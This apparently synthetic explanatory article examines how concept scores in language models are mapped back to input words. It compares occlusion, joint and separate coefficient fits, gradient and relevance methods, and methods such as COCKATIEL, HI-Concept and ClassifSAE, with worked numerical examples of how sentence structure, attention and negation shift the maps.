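# Mapping Concepts Back to Words: How Sentence Structure and the Individual Input Change the Attribution Map

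## What does it mean to map a concept back to words?

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that describes what a neural network computes in terms of ideas a person would recognise, such as "joy", "poor service" or "sports news". Researchers look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that goes with one such idea, then measure how strongly a given input produces that pattern. For a language model, a network trained on text, the input is a sentence or a longer passage, and the measurement is often a single number for the whole input. Most people who use these methods also want to know which words produced that number. Mapping a concept back to words means computing a score for each word and, usually, printing the text with the high-scoring words shaded.

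An attribution map may highlight different words for the same concept when a sentence is restructured, even if its meaning stays the same. The highlighted words nearly always differ between two different texts that express the concept, if only because the texts use different words. Whether such a change is a defect in the explanation or an accurate picture of the model depends on what the attribution scores measure.

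### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by giving each token a vector, a list of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the old ones, so there is still one vector per token at any depth. These are the model's internal vectors, and the space they lie in is its representation space.

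In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors mix along the way. The operation that mixes them is attention. For each token i it computes a set of positive weights that add up to one, spread over the tokens of the text, and it updates token i's vector with a weighted sum of material from those tokens. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a work on shortening prompts, gives the piece that token j contributes to token i as

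α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight, x_j is token j's current vector and f is a transformation that the model learned in training. Models such as BERT, a widely used text encoder, draw on the whole text for every token. Models that generate text from left to right draw only on the tokens up to and including i.

In a film review that contains "the plot dragged", the vector for "dragged" initially depends only on the token and its position. After one layer it also contains some information from "plot", and after a dozen layers it may contain a little from almost every token it can attend to. The vector therefore represents the word in its sentence, so rewriting the sentence can change the vector even if the word stays the same.

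### Concept vectors and concept scores

A concept vector is a direction in representation space that stands for a human-understandable idea. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term in work on image classifiers. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network and records the internal vectors at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. The same method works for text, for example with sentences that express joy and sentences that do not. Other methods, such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), find directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a network trained to represent each of a model's internal vectors using a few active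 features out of many.

Once there is a concept vector v, any internal vector z gets a concept score. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, define it as the dot product, which is the usual choice:

s(z) = z · v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. For example, with d = 2, the dot product of z = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, while z = (−1, 0.5) gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. A positive score means z points at least partly in the concept's direction. Some methods replace the dot product with a fitted coefficient or the activation of an SAE feature, but the result is still one number for each vector.

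Attention moves concept scores around along with everything else. Goldberg and colleagues work this out for an idealised piece of the attention mechanism that picks up and passes on nothing but the concept's direction. There, the score of token i after one layer is

s_i(new) = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

with λ a positive constant. A token that starts at zero ends up with a share of the other tokens' scores. So "was" can score on joy, without anything joyful about "was".

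### Why a sentence-level score has no words in it

*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) treats a text classifier as two functions applied in sequence, f(x) = ψ(φ(x)). The encoder φ turns the text x into an internal representation, and the classifier ψ turns that representation into class probabilities. The concepts come from the internal representation.

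In many text classifiers, only one vector crosses the cut. BERT puts an extra marker, the CLS token (for "classification"), in front of every text, and the classifier works from the vector at that position. In models that generate text, the corresponding vector is that of the last token before the label, which *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) uses for its concepts. A third option is to average the vectors of all tokens. A single vector for a whole text is called a sentence-level representation, and using one is standard. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, recommends the CLS token for concepts in classification and reserves token vectors for text generation.

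The concept score of that one vector is the sum z₁v₁ + … + z_d v_d, which has one term for each dimension of representation space (768 in the base version of BERT). An eight-word sentence and an eighty-word review are each represented by 768 numbers, which the sum reduces to a single score. None of the dimensions is a word, so no term gives the share of the score due to "acting" or "plot". The encoder takes in the information about which words mattered but does not output it in a labelled form.

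Averaging looks like a way around this. If z is the mean of T token vectors, then

s(z) = (1/T)(z₁ · v + z₂ · v + … + z_T · v)

where z₁ to z_T are now whole vectors, one per token. The score splits exactly into T parts, one for each position. But these are the mixed vectors from after attention. The part at the position of "dragged" contains contributions from "plot" and whatever else attention brought in, so the split is exact over positions in a layer and leaves the shares of the input words open.

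Mapping a concept back to words requires a separate procedure, called a back-projection, that turns the concept score into one score per input token. The easiest to picture is occlusion, which removes a word, runs the encoder again, and records how far the concept score drops. Other procedures use derivatives. For SAE features, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) describes the tracing as a separate step that uses the chain rule to link the feature to the internal vector, and then the internal vector to the input token.

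Back-projection came to text from images. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) produced heatmaps of single concepts in photographs and called them concept attribution maps. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues and *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues) produced word-level versions for text classifiers. Kim and colleagues had earlier turned to concepts partly to avoid pixel maps, which they criticized because each map covers only one picture and such local explanations can contradict each other for two inputs of the same class. Their measure estimates how much a class score would change if the internal vector moved slightly in the concept's direction. It gives one number per concept for a whole input, and they then pool these numbers over all the inputs of a class. Back-projection recovers the detail within each input that this measure leaves out, but its results again depend on the individual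 input.

### Three maps that look alike

A page of text with some words shaded for "joy" can show any of three quantities.

An activation map shows the concept score at each token, computed from that token's own internal vector. Goldberg and colleagues show one for a text passage and the concept "Joy", in which only a few of the words that annotators had marked as joyful stand out. The map shows where in a layer the concept's direction is present, but not which input words produced it. After several rounds of attention, the direction can be present at tokens other than the words that produced it.

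An attribution map estimates how much each input token contributed to a chosen quantity, called the attribution target. In an attribution map for a concept, the target is a concept score. In an attribution map for a prediction, it is a class probability or the raw class score from which the model computes that probability. Poché and colleagues show a map for a prediction, using the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and a BERT model that sorts text by emotion. The model outputs "joy", and "thrilled" gets most of the attribution. This map would be hard to distinguish by eye from a map for the "joy" concept in the example from Goldberg and colleagues, where "joy" is a direction inside the model rather than one of its output labels.

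| Map | Score of token t | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | z_t · v | The concept's direction is strong at this position in the chosen layer |
| Attribution map for a concept | s(x) − s(x without t) | The concept score drops when the token goes |
| Attribution map for a prediction | p(x) − p(x without t) | The class probability p drops when the token goes |

The formulas for the attribution maps are for occlusion, and derivative-based methods use different ones. A single piece of software can produce both kinds of concept map. For BERT, Zhao and colleagues back-project when the concept is on the CLS token, but at the intermediate layers they use each token's own score, which gives an activation map.

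A news item used by Le Bail and colleagues illustrates how concept maps can differ from a prediction map. It reports that Lithuania beat the United States at Olympic basketball. The correct label is Sport, but their model, a fine-tuned Pythia-1B, classified it as World. Three concepts were active, two related to Sport and one to world events, and each had its own word map. The world events concept responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the news agency's tag, probably because the tag appears so often in world news. A prediction map for "World" would have combined the effects of the sports concepts and the agency tag into a single shading, where they could offset each other. This is one sentence chosen as an illustration, and Le Bail and colleagues call derivative-based maps noisy and often diffuse. Fel and colleagues give a similar example for images, a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that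 a classifier labelled "shovel". The ordinary heatmap marks regions of the picture, while the concept maps separate "dirt" from "ski pants".

Most published tests of whether word maps are stable examine maps for predictions rather than for individual concepts. A prediction depends on many concepts and on the classifier ψ, so its map can change while the map for one concept stays the same, and vice versa. A result about either kind of map is therefore at best weak evidence about the other.

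*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses "concept attribution" for the opposite direction, from concepts forward to the output. There, the term means identifying which internal concepts did most to produce a given stretch of generated text. That use is reasonable, but it involves no map over the input.

### The same review, built twice

Sentence structure means how a sentence is built: its word order, its voice (active or passive), its use of negation, its clauses and its length, as distinct from what it means. Take a two-part verdict on a film:

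- "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged."
- "Although the plot dragged, the acting was superb."

The two versions share seven of their eight words, differing only in "but" and "although". The clauses have changed places, and the remark about the plot has gone from an independent clause to a subordinate one.

For the concept "weak plot", a reader would expect "plot" and "dragged" to carry most of the score in both versions, "acting" and "superb" to carry little, and the conjunctions almost none, regardless of where the words appear. The expectation is weaker for a prediction. Many people would read the version that ends on the dragging plot as a mild complaint and the version that ends on the superb acting as a mild recommendation. A sentiment classifier that gives them different probabilities is not obviously wrong, and that difference would be a reason for its prediction map to change.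 Even this pair therefore differs slightly in meaning, because the two versions state the same facts with different emphasis.

The computation does not guarantee the result a reader expects. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "dragged" can contain information from "acting" and "superb" only if they come earlier in the sentence, as they do in the "but" version but not in the "although" version.

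Comparing the two maps of this review isolates the effect of sentence structure about as well as any pair of real sentences can. This comparison is easy to confuse with one between texts that share little besides a concept. For example, "The story never gets going" and "Two hours in, I had stopped caring who did it" both express a weak plot but have no content words in common. Differences between the maps of one concept on different inputs are called instance-to-instance variation. Some of this variation is correct, because a map can only mark words that are in the text. Sentence structure contributes to this variation along with vocabulary, topic and length, and the maps alone do not separate their effects.

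Both comparisons need a baseline, which comes from explaining the same text twice with a different random seed or back-projection method. The difference between the two maps is the noise floor. Some procedures choose at random which words to mask, so a new seed gives a somewhat different map. The concept vector is another source of noise. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a vector, so they train each one many times, typically 500, and keep only concepts whose scores are consistent. Their check is for images and for one score per class, but word maps have the same problem because a slightly different v gives slightly different scores. Changing the method gives a higher noise floor than changing the seed, because occlusion and derivatives measure different things, while two seeds estimate the same quantity.

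Suppose that "dragged" accounts for 40% of the "weak plot" score in one version of the review and 25% in the other. If relearning the concept vector with a new seed also shifts that share by 15 points on an unchanged sentence, the change in sentence structure may not have caused the difference.

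## How is a concept score divided among the words?

Occlusion, derivatives and a direct reading of each token's vector are all defensible ways to divide a concept score among the words of a text, but they can highlight different words in the same sentence even with the same concept vector. Comparing two sentences therefore requires using the same method for both. Even within one method, a word's score can change from zero to negative depending on whether the program fits concepts one at a time or all together.

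### Reading the score at each token

The procedure that takes the least compute is to run the model once and print an activation map, which gives z_t · v for every token t at the chosen layer. In any such map, attention may have moved the concept's direction away from the words that produced it.

Direct reading also requires a concept vector that is meaningful at ordinary token positions. A typical SAE is trained on the vectors of a very large number of tokens, so its features apply to single tokens. ClassifSAE, an SAE that Le Bail and colleagues built for text classification, is trained on only one vector per text, its sentence-level representation. Its training doesn't cover the other positions, so a feature for sports news might not activate predictably at the word "basketball".

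Token vectors at an early layer are still close to the words, but a concept that depends on the whole sentence may hardly exist there yet, while at a late layer the concept exists but attention has had many chances to spread it across tokens. Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at each layer of a Pythia-1B model that sorts news by topic, and checked how often the model's prediction stayed the same when a reconstruction from the concepts replaced the original vector. The rate fell steadily towards the earlier layers, where the model has not yet gathered the information about the sentence into that one vector. This supports the claim about early layers only indirectly, because the experiment used one vector per text and not the vectors of all tokens.

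### Removing a word and refitting the concept

COCKATIEL (Jourdan et al., 2023) applies occlusion to concept scores in text. Its concept score is a fitted coefficient instead of a dot product.

The analyst first collects texts that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into excerpts, and records one internal vector per excerpt near the end of the model. With n excerpts and p entries per vector, these form a matrix A with n rows and p columns. All entries have to be zero or positive. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, Jourdan and colleagues ensured this by adding an operation to the classifier that replaces negative numbers with zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

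A ≈ U Wᵀ, minimising ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Column k of W is the concept vector w_k. Entry (i, k) of U is the amount of concept k in excerpt i. Because these amounts cannot be negative, the factorisation builds each excerpt's vector by adding concepts together and cannot use one concept to cancel another.

For a new sentence with internal vector a, the matrix W stays fixed and the program fits only the coefficient:

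u_k(a) = the number u ≥ 0 that minimises ½ ‖a − u w_k‖²

It then replaces word j with a zero, runs the encoder on the altered sentence to get a new vector a₋ⱼ, fits the coefficient again and takes the difference:

φ_j = u_k(a) − u_k(a₋ⱼ)

A positive φ_j means that the sentence contained more of the concept with word j than without it. Scoring a sentence of T words takes T + 1 runs of the encoder. In the printed map, each word is coloured by its highest-scoring concept. This fits several concepts on one page but doesn't show when a word matters to two of them.

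Jourdan and colleagues give two reasons for using occlusion. First, it treats the encoder as a black box, so they do not have to trace the score back through the attention layers, where different sets of weights can lead to the same output. Second, a 2021 comparison by Fel, Cadène and others found occlusion more faithful than five alternatives on BERT and on an older kind of text model. That comparison assessed explanations of predictions, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over to concepts. Occlusion also assumes that text with a gap in it can be fairly compared with the original, but a model that rarely saw such gaps in training may react to the gap itself.

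How much text to remove at a time is a separate choice. Jourdan and colleagues learn their concepts from whole sentences or texts because they consider one or two words usually too vague to define a concept. To make the map, they remove either single words or whole clauses, which an automatic tagger identifies. They show the same film-review sentences both ways and describe a trade-off between fine detail and ease of interpretation. They advise trying both, but not removing clauses if the concepts came from single words.

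In a hypothetical example, the "weak plot" coefficient is 0.6 for "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged", and removing "plot", "dragged" or the whole clause lowers it to 0.1. The two words and the clause then each score 0.5. The word scores add up to 1.0, more than the entire coefficient, because the concept needs both words and each gets full credit. In "The plot was dull and tedious", removing either "dull" or "tedious" leaves the other to express the concept, so both words may score close to zero while the clause scores 0.5. Removing whole clauses avoids both distortions as long as the words that interact are in the same clause, but the resulting map cannot show which word in the clause mattered.

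Jourdan and colleagues used beer reviews to test how well the results agree with human readers. Annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 of the reviews. The classifier learned only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. For each aspect, the researchers searched for the concept that best matched the annotators' passages and computed its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the concept's text that annotators had also marked) with recall (the share of the annotators' text that the concept covered).

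With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's average F1 was 47.0, against 40.9 for ConRAT, the best of five rival methods. With 10 concepts the gap was much wider, 45.5 to 23.8. The F1 of the 20-concept version varied a lot by aspect, with 69.4 for appearance but 32.4 for palate. Its average precision was 40.6, below ConRAT's 43.8, although Jourdan and colleagues claim an advantage in precision as well. Its F1 was higher because it found more of what the annotators had marked (recall of 58.4 against 39.7), though it also selected a good deal that they had not.

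These figures are for the best match among the available concepts, chosen using the annotations. According to the caption of the beer example, the factorisation step finds the aspects, so the test seems to evaluate the concepts more than the occlusion scores of single words. Agreement with annotators is also not the same as faithfulness, since a model may well use words that no person would mark.

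### One word, two solvers

COCKATIEL's formula, as published, fits concept k on its own. CRAFT, the earlier method for images by Fel and colleagues on which COCKATIEL builds, fits the coefficients of all r concepts together:

minimise ½ ‖a − (u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u_r w_r)‖² with every u ≥ 0

The difference changes the map, even though it looks like a programming detail. For example, a model might have two-dimensional vectors and two concepts, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1). The full sentence has the internal vector (2, 1), and removing a certain word changes it to (2, 0).

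When concept 1 is fitted alone, its coefficient is a · w₁ / (w₁ · w₁), which is 2 both before and after the word is removed, so the word's score is 0. When the two concepts are fitted together, their coefficients before the removal are 1 and 1, because 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (2, 1). After the removal they are 2 and 0, because 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). Concept 1's coefficient rises from 1 to 2, so the word's score for that concept is 1 − 2 = −1.

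| Fit | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concept 1, both together | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Concept 2 alone | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Concept 2, both together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encoder, the concepts and the sentence are the same in every row. In the joint fit, concept 2 accounts for part of the first coordinate while the word is present. When the word is removed, concept 2 drops out and concept 1 accounts for the whole coordinate. The vector does not move along w₁ at all, although a reader who sees −1 on the map may conclude that the word counts against concept 1.

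The separate fit is the dot product divided by a constant, so its map is the same as an occlusion map for the dot product, apart from scale. It does not depend on which other concepts the analyst has found. But the concept vectors, weighted by its coefficients, do not add up to the original vector. For the vector (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (1, 1) = (3.5, 1.5). The joint fit reproduces the vector and matches how the factorisation defined the coefficients, but adding or dropping one concept can change the word maps of the others.

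The two fits agree when the concept vectors are perpendicular. Vectors with no negative entries are perpendicular only if no dimension is positive in both, so some overlap is likely in practice, and it is likely to increase with the number of concepts. Anyone publishing a map should therefore state which fit produced it.

### Differentiating through the factorisation

Occlusion tests large changes, one word at a time. Derivatives measure the effect of very small changes to all the inputs at once, and usually need fewer runs of the model. To get them for a fitted coefficient u, the chain rule needs two factors:

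∂u/∂x = (∂u/∂a) × (∂a/∂x)

where x is the input and a the internal vector. The second factor is routine, because every deep-learning library can compute it. The first is awkward because u has no formula. A solver finds it by repeated adjustment.

Fel and colleagues dealt with this problem for photographs. If we dropped the condition u ≥ 0 and solved a = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ as an ordinary linear system, with a pseudo-inverse where no exact solution exists, we would get derivatives of a different quantity from the one in the explanation. For the two concepts above and the vector (1, 2), the linear system gives u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 2, a negative amount of concept 1, while the constrained fit gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.5.

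CRAFT uses implicit differentiation instead. At the solution, u and a satisfy a set of optimality conditions, which can be written as F(u, a) = 0. If a changes slightly, u has to change in such a way that the conditions still hold, and this requirement fixes the derivative:

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ (∂F/∂a)

The calculation uses the final solution but not the steps that led to it. It also needs some quantities from the optimality conditions that the usual software does not return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

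In the example, when both coefficients are above zero, the joint solution is u₁ = a₁ − a₂ and u₂ = a₂. The derivative of u₁ is then (1, −1), so anything in the input that raises the second coordinate counts against concept 1. If the program fits concept 1 alone, the derivative is (1, 0). The choice of fit therefore affects gradient maps in the same way as occlusion maps. If a coefficient is zero and stays zero under small changes to the input, its derivative is zero and the gradient map is blank, even if a larger change would bring the concept in.

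Any gradient-based attribution method can produce a concept map once ∂u/∂a is available. Fel and colleagues point out that occlusion and similar methods also work and need only a new fit for each altered image.

They also measured whether the maps help people, which few papers on text methods have done. Participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. On a task with huskies and wolves, concepts without maps scored 1.38 and concepts with maps 1.53. On fossil leaves the scores were 1.12 and 1.15. On two species of fox they were 0.88 and 0.87, slightly worse than no explanation. The maps made a clear difference on one of the three tasks. The results could differ for text, because a concept's location in a photograph is often visible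 without a map, whereas a word's contribution to a concept usually is not.

### Passing relevance back from the CLS vector

HI-Concept, the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a dot product. The score of concept i for text x is

p_i(x) = φ(x) · c_i if this is at least β, and 0 otherwise

where φ(x) is the CLS vector, c_i the concept vector and β a threshold. The method learns the concept vectors together with a small network that rebuilds φ(x) from the scores. Training favours vectors that let the classifier reach its original predictions from the rebuilt vector, that keep the rebuilt vector close to the original, and that differ from one another while lying close to real examples. The final condition gives the method its name, which is short for "high impact": deleting a concept should change the predictions as much as possible.

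On film reviews with BERT, deleting a concept had an average impact of 0.104, compared with 0.057 for the best of four other methods. Training favours concepts that affect the model's decision, so their word maps may look more like prediction maps than the maps of concepts trained only to rebuild the vector.

To get from the CLS vector to the words, Zhao and colleagues borrow a method for visualising transformers that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021. It combines three techniques:

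- Relevance propagation starts with the score at the end of the network and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the layer above.
- Gradients show how strongly the score reacts to each attention connection.
- Rollout chains the connections of successive layers together, so that a path from the CLS position to an input token counts through all the layers and not just the last one.

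The method produces one score per token, s_1(c_i) to s_T(c_i), and then normalises the scores. It uses the internal workings of the attention layers, which Jourdan and colleagues preferred to avoid. It is much faster than removing words one by one, but it depends on the propagation rules accurately describing how information moves through the model, and more than one set of rules is reasonable.

Normalising removes the size of the scores. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for one concept and 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 for another. Dividing each concept's scores by their total gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for both, although the second concept is barely present. Zhao and colleagues restore the size when they combine concepts. Their impact score for a token sums p_i(x) × s_t(c_i) over the three concepts with the highest scores in the text. Anyone reading the map of a single concept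 needs to see p_i(x) beside it.

The threshold also means that a small edit to a sentence can remove a concept score entirely. Le Bail and colleagues give the recommended threshold, β, as one divided by the number of concepts, or 0.05 for 20 concepts. If an edit lowers the dot product from 0.06 to 0.04, the concept score falls from 0.06 to zero, leaving no score to map back to the words.

### From an SAE feature to the token embeddings

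In an SAE, the concept score is the activation of a feature. For an internal vector h, the activations of all the features are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are weights learned in training and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. ClassifSAE keeps the ten largest activations for each text and discards the rest. During training, a small classifier has to reproduce the language model's predictions from a subset of the features, which concentrates the information relevant to the task in that subset. Le Bail and colleagues treat only those features as concepts.

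For the word maps they use Integrated Gradients, a method that compares the text with a baseline, often an input of all zeros. It moves from the baseline b to the real input x in small steps and averages the derivatives along the way. For entry e of token t's embedding, the vector that the model reads in for that token, the score is

(x_te − b_te) × the average of ∂z_k/∂x_te along the path

where z_k is the activation of feature k. Adding up the scores of all the entries gives one number per token. For a smooth function, these numbers sum to exactly z_k(x) − z_k(b). Occlusion has no such guarantee, as the two words with 0.5 each showed.

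An SAE that keeps only the ten largest activations is not smooth, however. If a feature enters the top ten partway along the path, its activation jumps from zero to a positive value. Derivatives don't capture jumps, so the token scores may not add up to the activation. The size of the gap depends on the text, and comparing the sum of the scores with the activation shows how large it is.

Le Bail and colleagues compared their maps with those for HI-Concept's concepts on the news item about Lithuanian basketball players, and judged that the HI-Concept maps offered no meaningful insight. Because they used Integrated Gradients for both sets of concepts, the comparison gives some evidence about the concepts, from one sentence, but does not test the relevance propagation that HI-Concept itself uses. They also write that there are still few methods, beyond simple Integrated Gradients, that link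 a concept to both the input words and the model's output.

### Starting from the words

LACOAT, the method in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), works in the reverse order. It first picks out the words that matter to the prediction, then looks up a concept for each.

LACOAT defines a concept as a cluster of word vectors rather than a direction. It collects the internal vectors for up to 20 occurrences of each word in the training texts and groups similar vectors into 400 clusters for sentiment and 600 for parts of speech. Because the vectors depend on context, the verb "trump" and the surname "Trump" can end up in different clusters. For a new text, Integrated Gradients scores each token's contribution to the prediction. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together make up half of the total score, and a simple classifier assigns each one's vector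 to a cluster. A separate language model then describes in plain English what the cluster and the text have in common.

LACOAT therefore attributes the prediction to words, even though it outputs a list of concepts. In the review that praises the acting and complains about the plot, a sentiment classifier might rely almost entirely on "superb". LACOAT would then look up a concept for "superb" but not for "dragged", even though "dragged" clearly expresses a weak plot. This is useful for explaining the decision, but it does not divide a concept score among the words.

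The lookup also becomes less accurate deeper in the model. For sentiment with BERT, the classifier chose the right cluster for every test vector at the first layer but for only 68% at the last, although the right cluster was among its top five 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues think this is because the last layer's vectors lie close together. They find that layer's explanations the most informative, but for sentiment its highest-attribution token is the CLS token, so the concept LACOAT returns is a group of whole sentences and does not single out any word.

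To test faithfulness, they subtracted the average vector of the chosen cluster from the CLS vector of a RoBERTa model and counted how many predictions changed. For sentiment, 44% changed, against 0.14% when they subtracted random vectors of the same length. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, only 9% changed. The sentiment result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because about 95% of the last-layer clusters in that model consist almost entirely of either positive or negative texts. Subtracting a cluster's average therefore removes much of the sentiment signal, whichever concept the cluster represents.

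Yu and colleagues also asked four people to rate the usefulness of explanations from LACOAT, COCKATIEL and plain Integrated Gradients on a scale from 1 to 3. LACOAT tied with or beat both others on 89% of the texts, but agreement among the raters was only fair. The ratings cover whole explanations, including the plain-English summary, so they do not show which method divides credit among words most accurately.

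### What current software offers

The methods of 2022 and 2023 established the basic options, and later software has made many of their components easier to use. Interpreto, the library that Poché and colleagues describe, includes ten attribution methods for text. Four alter the input: occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and a method based on Sobol indices. The other six, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, use gradients. Users can choose scores for tokens, words (the default) or whole sentences.

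How token scores are combined into word scores is another choice that can change the map. If a model splits a word into three pieces with scores of 0.1 each, adding them gives the word 0.3, while averaging them gives it 0.1. Yu and colleagues average the scores. Addition favours long and rare words, because models tend to split them into more pieces.

Interpreto also has 15 ways to learn concepts, including non-negative matrix factorisation and several kinds of SAE. Users can interpret a concept through its top words, the examples that activate it most, or a label from a language model. But the ten attribution methods explain predictions, and the 2026 version of the paper lists making them compatible with the concept tools as planned work. COCKATIEL's occlusion step for concepts is not among the listed features, although Fanny Jourdan is one of the library's main authors. Users who want a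 word map for a concept have to build it themselves. The library lets them replace the part that runs the model, so in principle they can have it return a concept score instead of a class score and keep the existing code for removing words and collecting the results. They then have to choose the layer, the fit, the unit to remove and the normalisation.

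## Why does the same concept fall on different words in different sentences?

Even when the model, layer, concept vector and back-projection method stay the same, "dragged" may receive most of the "weak plot" score in one review, none of it in the next and a negative share in a third. Part of this variation comes from the model, which computes the concept differently in different sentences, and a map that changes for that reason is correct. The rest comes from the procedure that turns the concept score into word scores. Researchers have studied both sources in text, although many of their experiments measure a prediction or a general property of the token vectors rather than a concept.

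### Attention weighs each word against the others

One round of attention is enough to show the effect. The sentence-level representation z is then a single sum of the material f(x_j) from each word j, weighted by attention:

z = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + α_T f(x_T)

The concept score is then

s = z · v = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_T g_T

where g_j = f(x_j) · v is the amount of the concept in word j's own material. The weights depend on match scores e_j, which compare each word with the position that collects the information (the CLS token, for example):

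α_j = exp(e_j) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_T))

A gradient map needs the effect on s of a small change in word i. Such a change alters g_i. It also alters e_i, and with it every weight in the sentence, because the weights have to add up to one. If the collecting position stays fixed, the product rule gives

∂s/∂x_i = α_i ∂g_i/∂x_i + Σ_j g_j ∂α_j/∂x_i

Raising e_i slightly raises α_i at the rate α_i(1 − α_i) and lowers every other α_j at the rate α_iα_j. Putting these rates into the sum leaves

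∂s/∂x_i = α_i ∂g_i/∂x_i + α_i (g_i − s) ∂e_i/∂x_i

Every other word in the sentence affects this result, because all of them contribute to both the denominator of α_i and s, the attention-weighted average of g over the sentence. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the exact derivative for a full self-attention layer, where every word is also a collecting position. That derivative has the same two terms, plus a third for the change in what the word itself attends to.

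Suppose "dragged" has g = 1 and an attention weight of 0.5 in two reviews. In the first review, the remaining attention goes to words with g = 0, so s = 0.5 and α(g − s) = 0.25. In the second, it goes to "interminable", which has g = 1.5, so s = 1.25 and α(g − s) = −0.125. Extra attention to "dragged" therefore raises the concept score in the first review but lowers it in the second, where it takes attention away from a word with a higher g.

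Occlusion has the same dependence. If deleting word i takes it out of the sum, and the remaining weights grow until they add up to one again, the concept score drops by

s − s(without i) = α_i (g_i − s) / (1 − α_i)

The score for "dragged" is 0.5 in the review with no other cue and −0.25 in the one with "interminable". The negative score means only that "dragged" expresses the concept less strongly than the rest of the sentence, but a reader of the map would probably conclude that the word counts against a weak plot.

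A real transformer repeats this in every layer, and each layer has several sets of weights, called heads. After the first layer, g_i also depends on the other words. All of this is part of the model's computation.

The attention weights α make a poor attribution map. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that once a text has clearly more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in the base version of BERT), infinitely many other sets of weights produce exactly the same output. When they removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the remainder resembled the raw weights less as the texts got longer. Text length alone therefore changes how much we can learn from a picture of the attention weights.

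### Negation

Some words change what other words contribute. A simple illustration is the score

s = good × (1 − 2 × not)

where each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For "good", the score is 1, and removing the word lowers it to 0, so "good" scores 1. For "not good", the score is −1, and removing "good" raises it to 0, so "good" scores −1. The formula is the same in both cases, and both maps describe it correctly.

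The model lowers the attribution to "good" in the phrase "not good", but the attribution method determines by how much. Occlusion gives "good" −1 and "not" −2, which add up to −3 even though the model scores the phrase −1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, gives "good" 0 and "not" −1. "Good" gets 0 because the derivative with respect to it is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, and the two halves cancel.

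Real language models do reverse the sentiment of negated words. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) learned a sentiment direction from short templated film reviews and measured it at individual tokens in GPT-2 small. In "You never fail", the token "fail" is negative after the first layer and positive several layers later. Across 27 such examples, the sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on which of five methods was used to find the direction. The evidence comes from a handful of sentences and a small, old model, but it shows that two activation maps of a concept in the same sentence can colour a word in opposite ways if they come from different layers.

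### The role of a word in its sentence

"The clever doctor helped the lawyer" and "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" contain the same words. If a model simply added up one vector per word, both sentences would have the same representation, and no concept score could tell them apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models instead bind each word to its role, such as subject or object. Their formula for the representation is

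E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is a vector for word i, r_i is a vector for its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b are fitted. They found that vectors of this form closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, a model from OpenAI, they could edit the representation so that "clever" moved from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if it had read the other sentence.

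The dot product of E with a concept vector is a sum of one term for each pair of word and role, plus a constant. For the concept "clever doctor", for example, the word "clever" could contribute 1 when it describes the subject and 0 when it describes the object. A map that shows this change is correct. However, McCoy and colleagues did not compute word maps, and their formula does not let one word reverse another's contribution unless "negated" is itself one of the roles.

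### A second cue for the same concept

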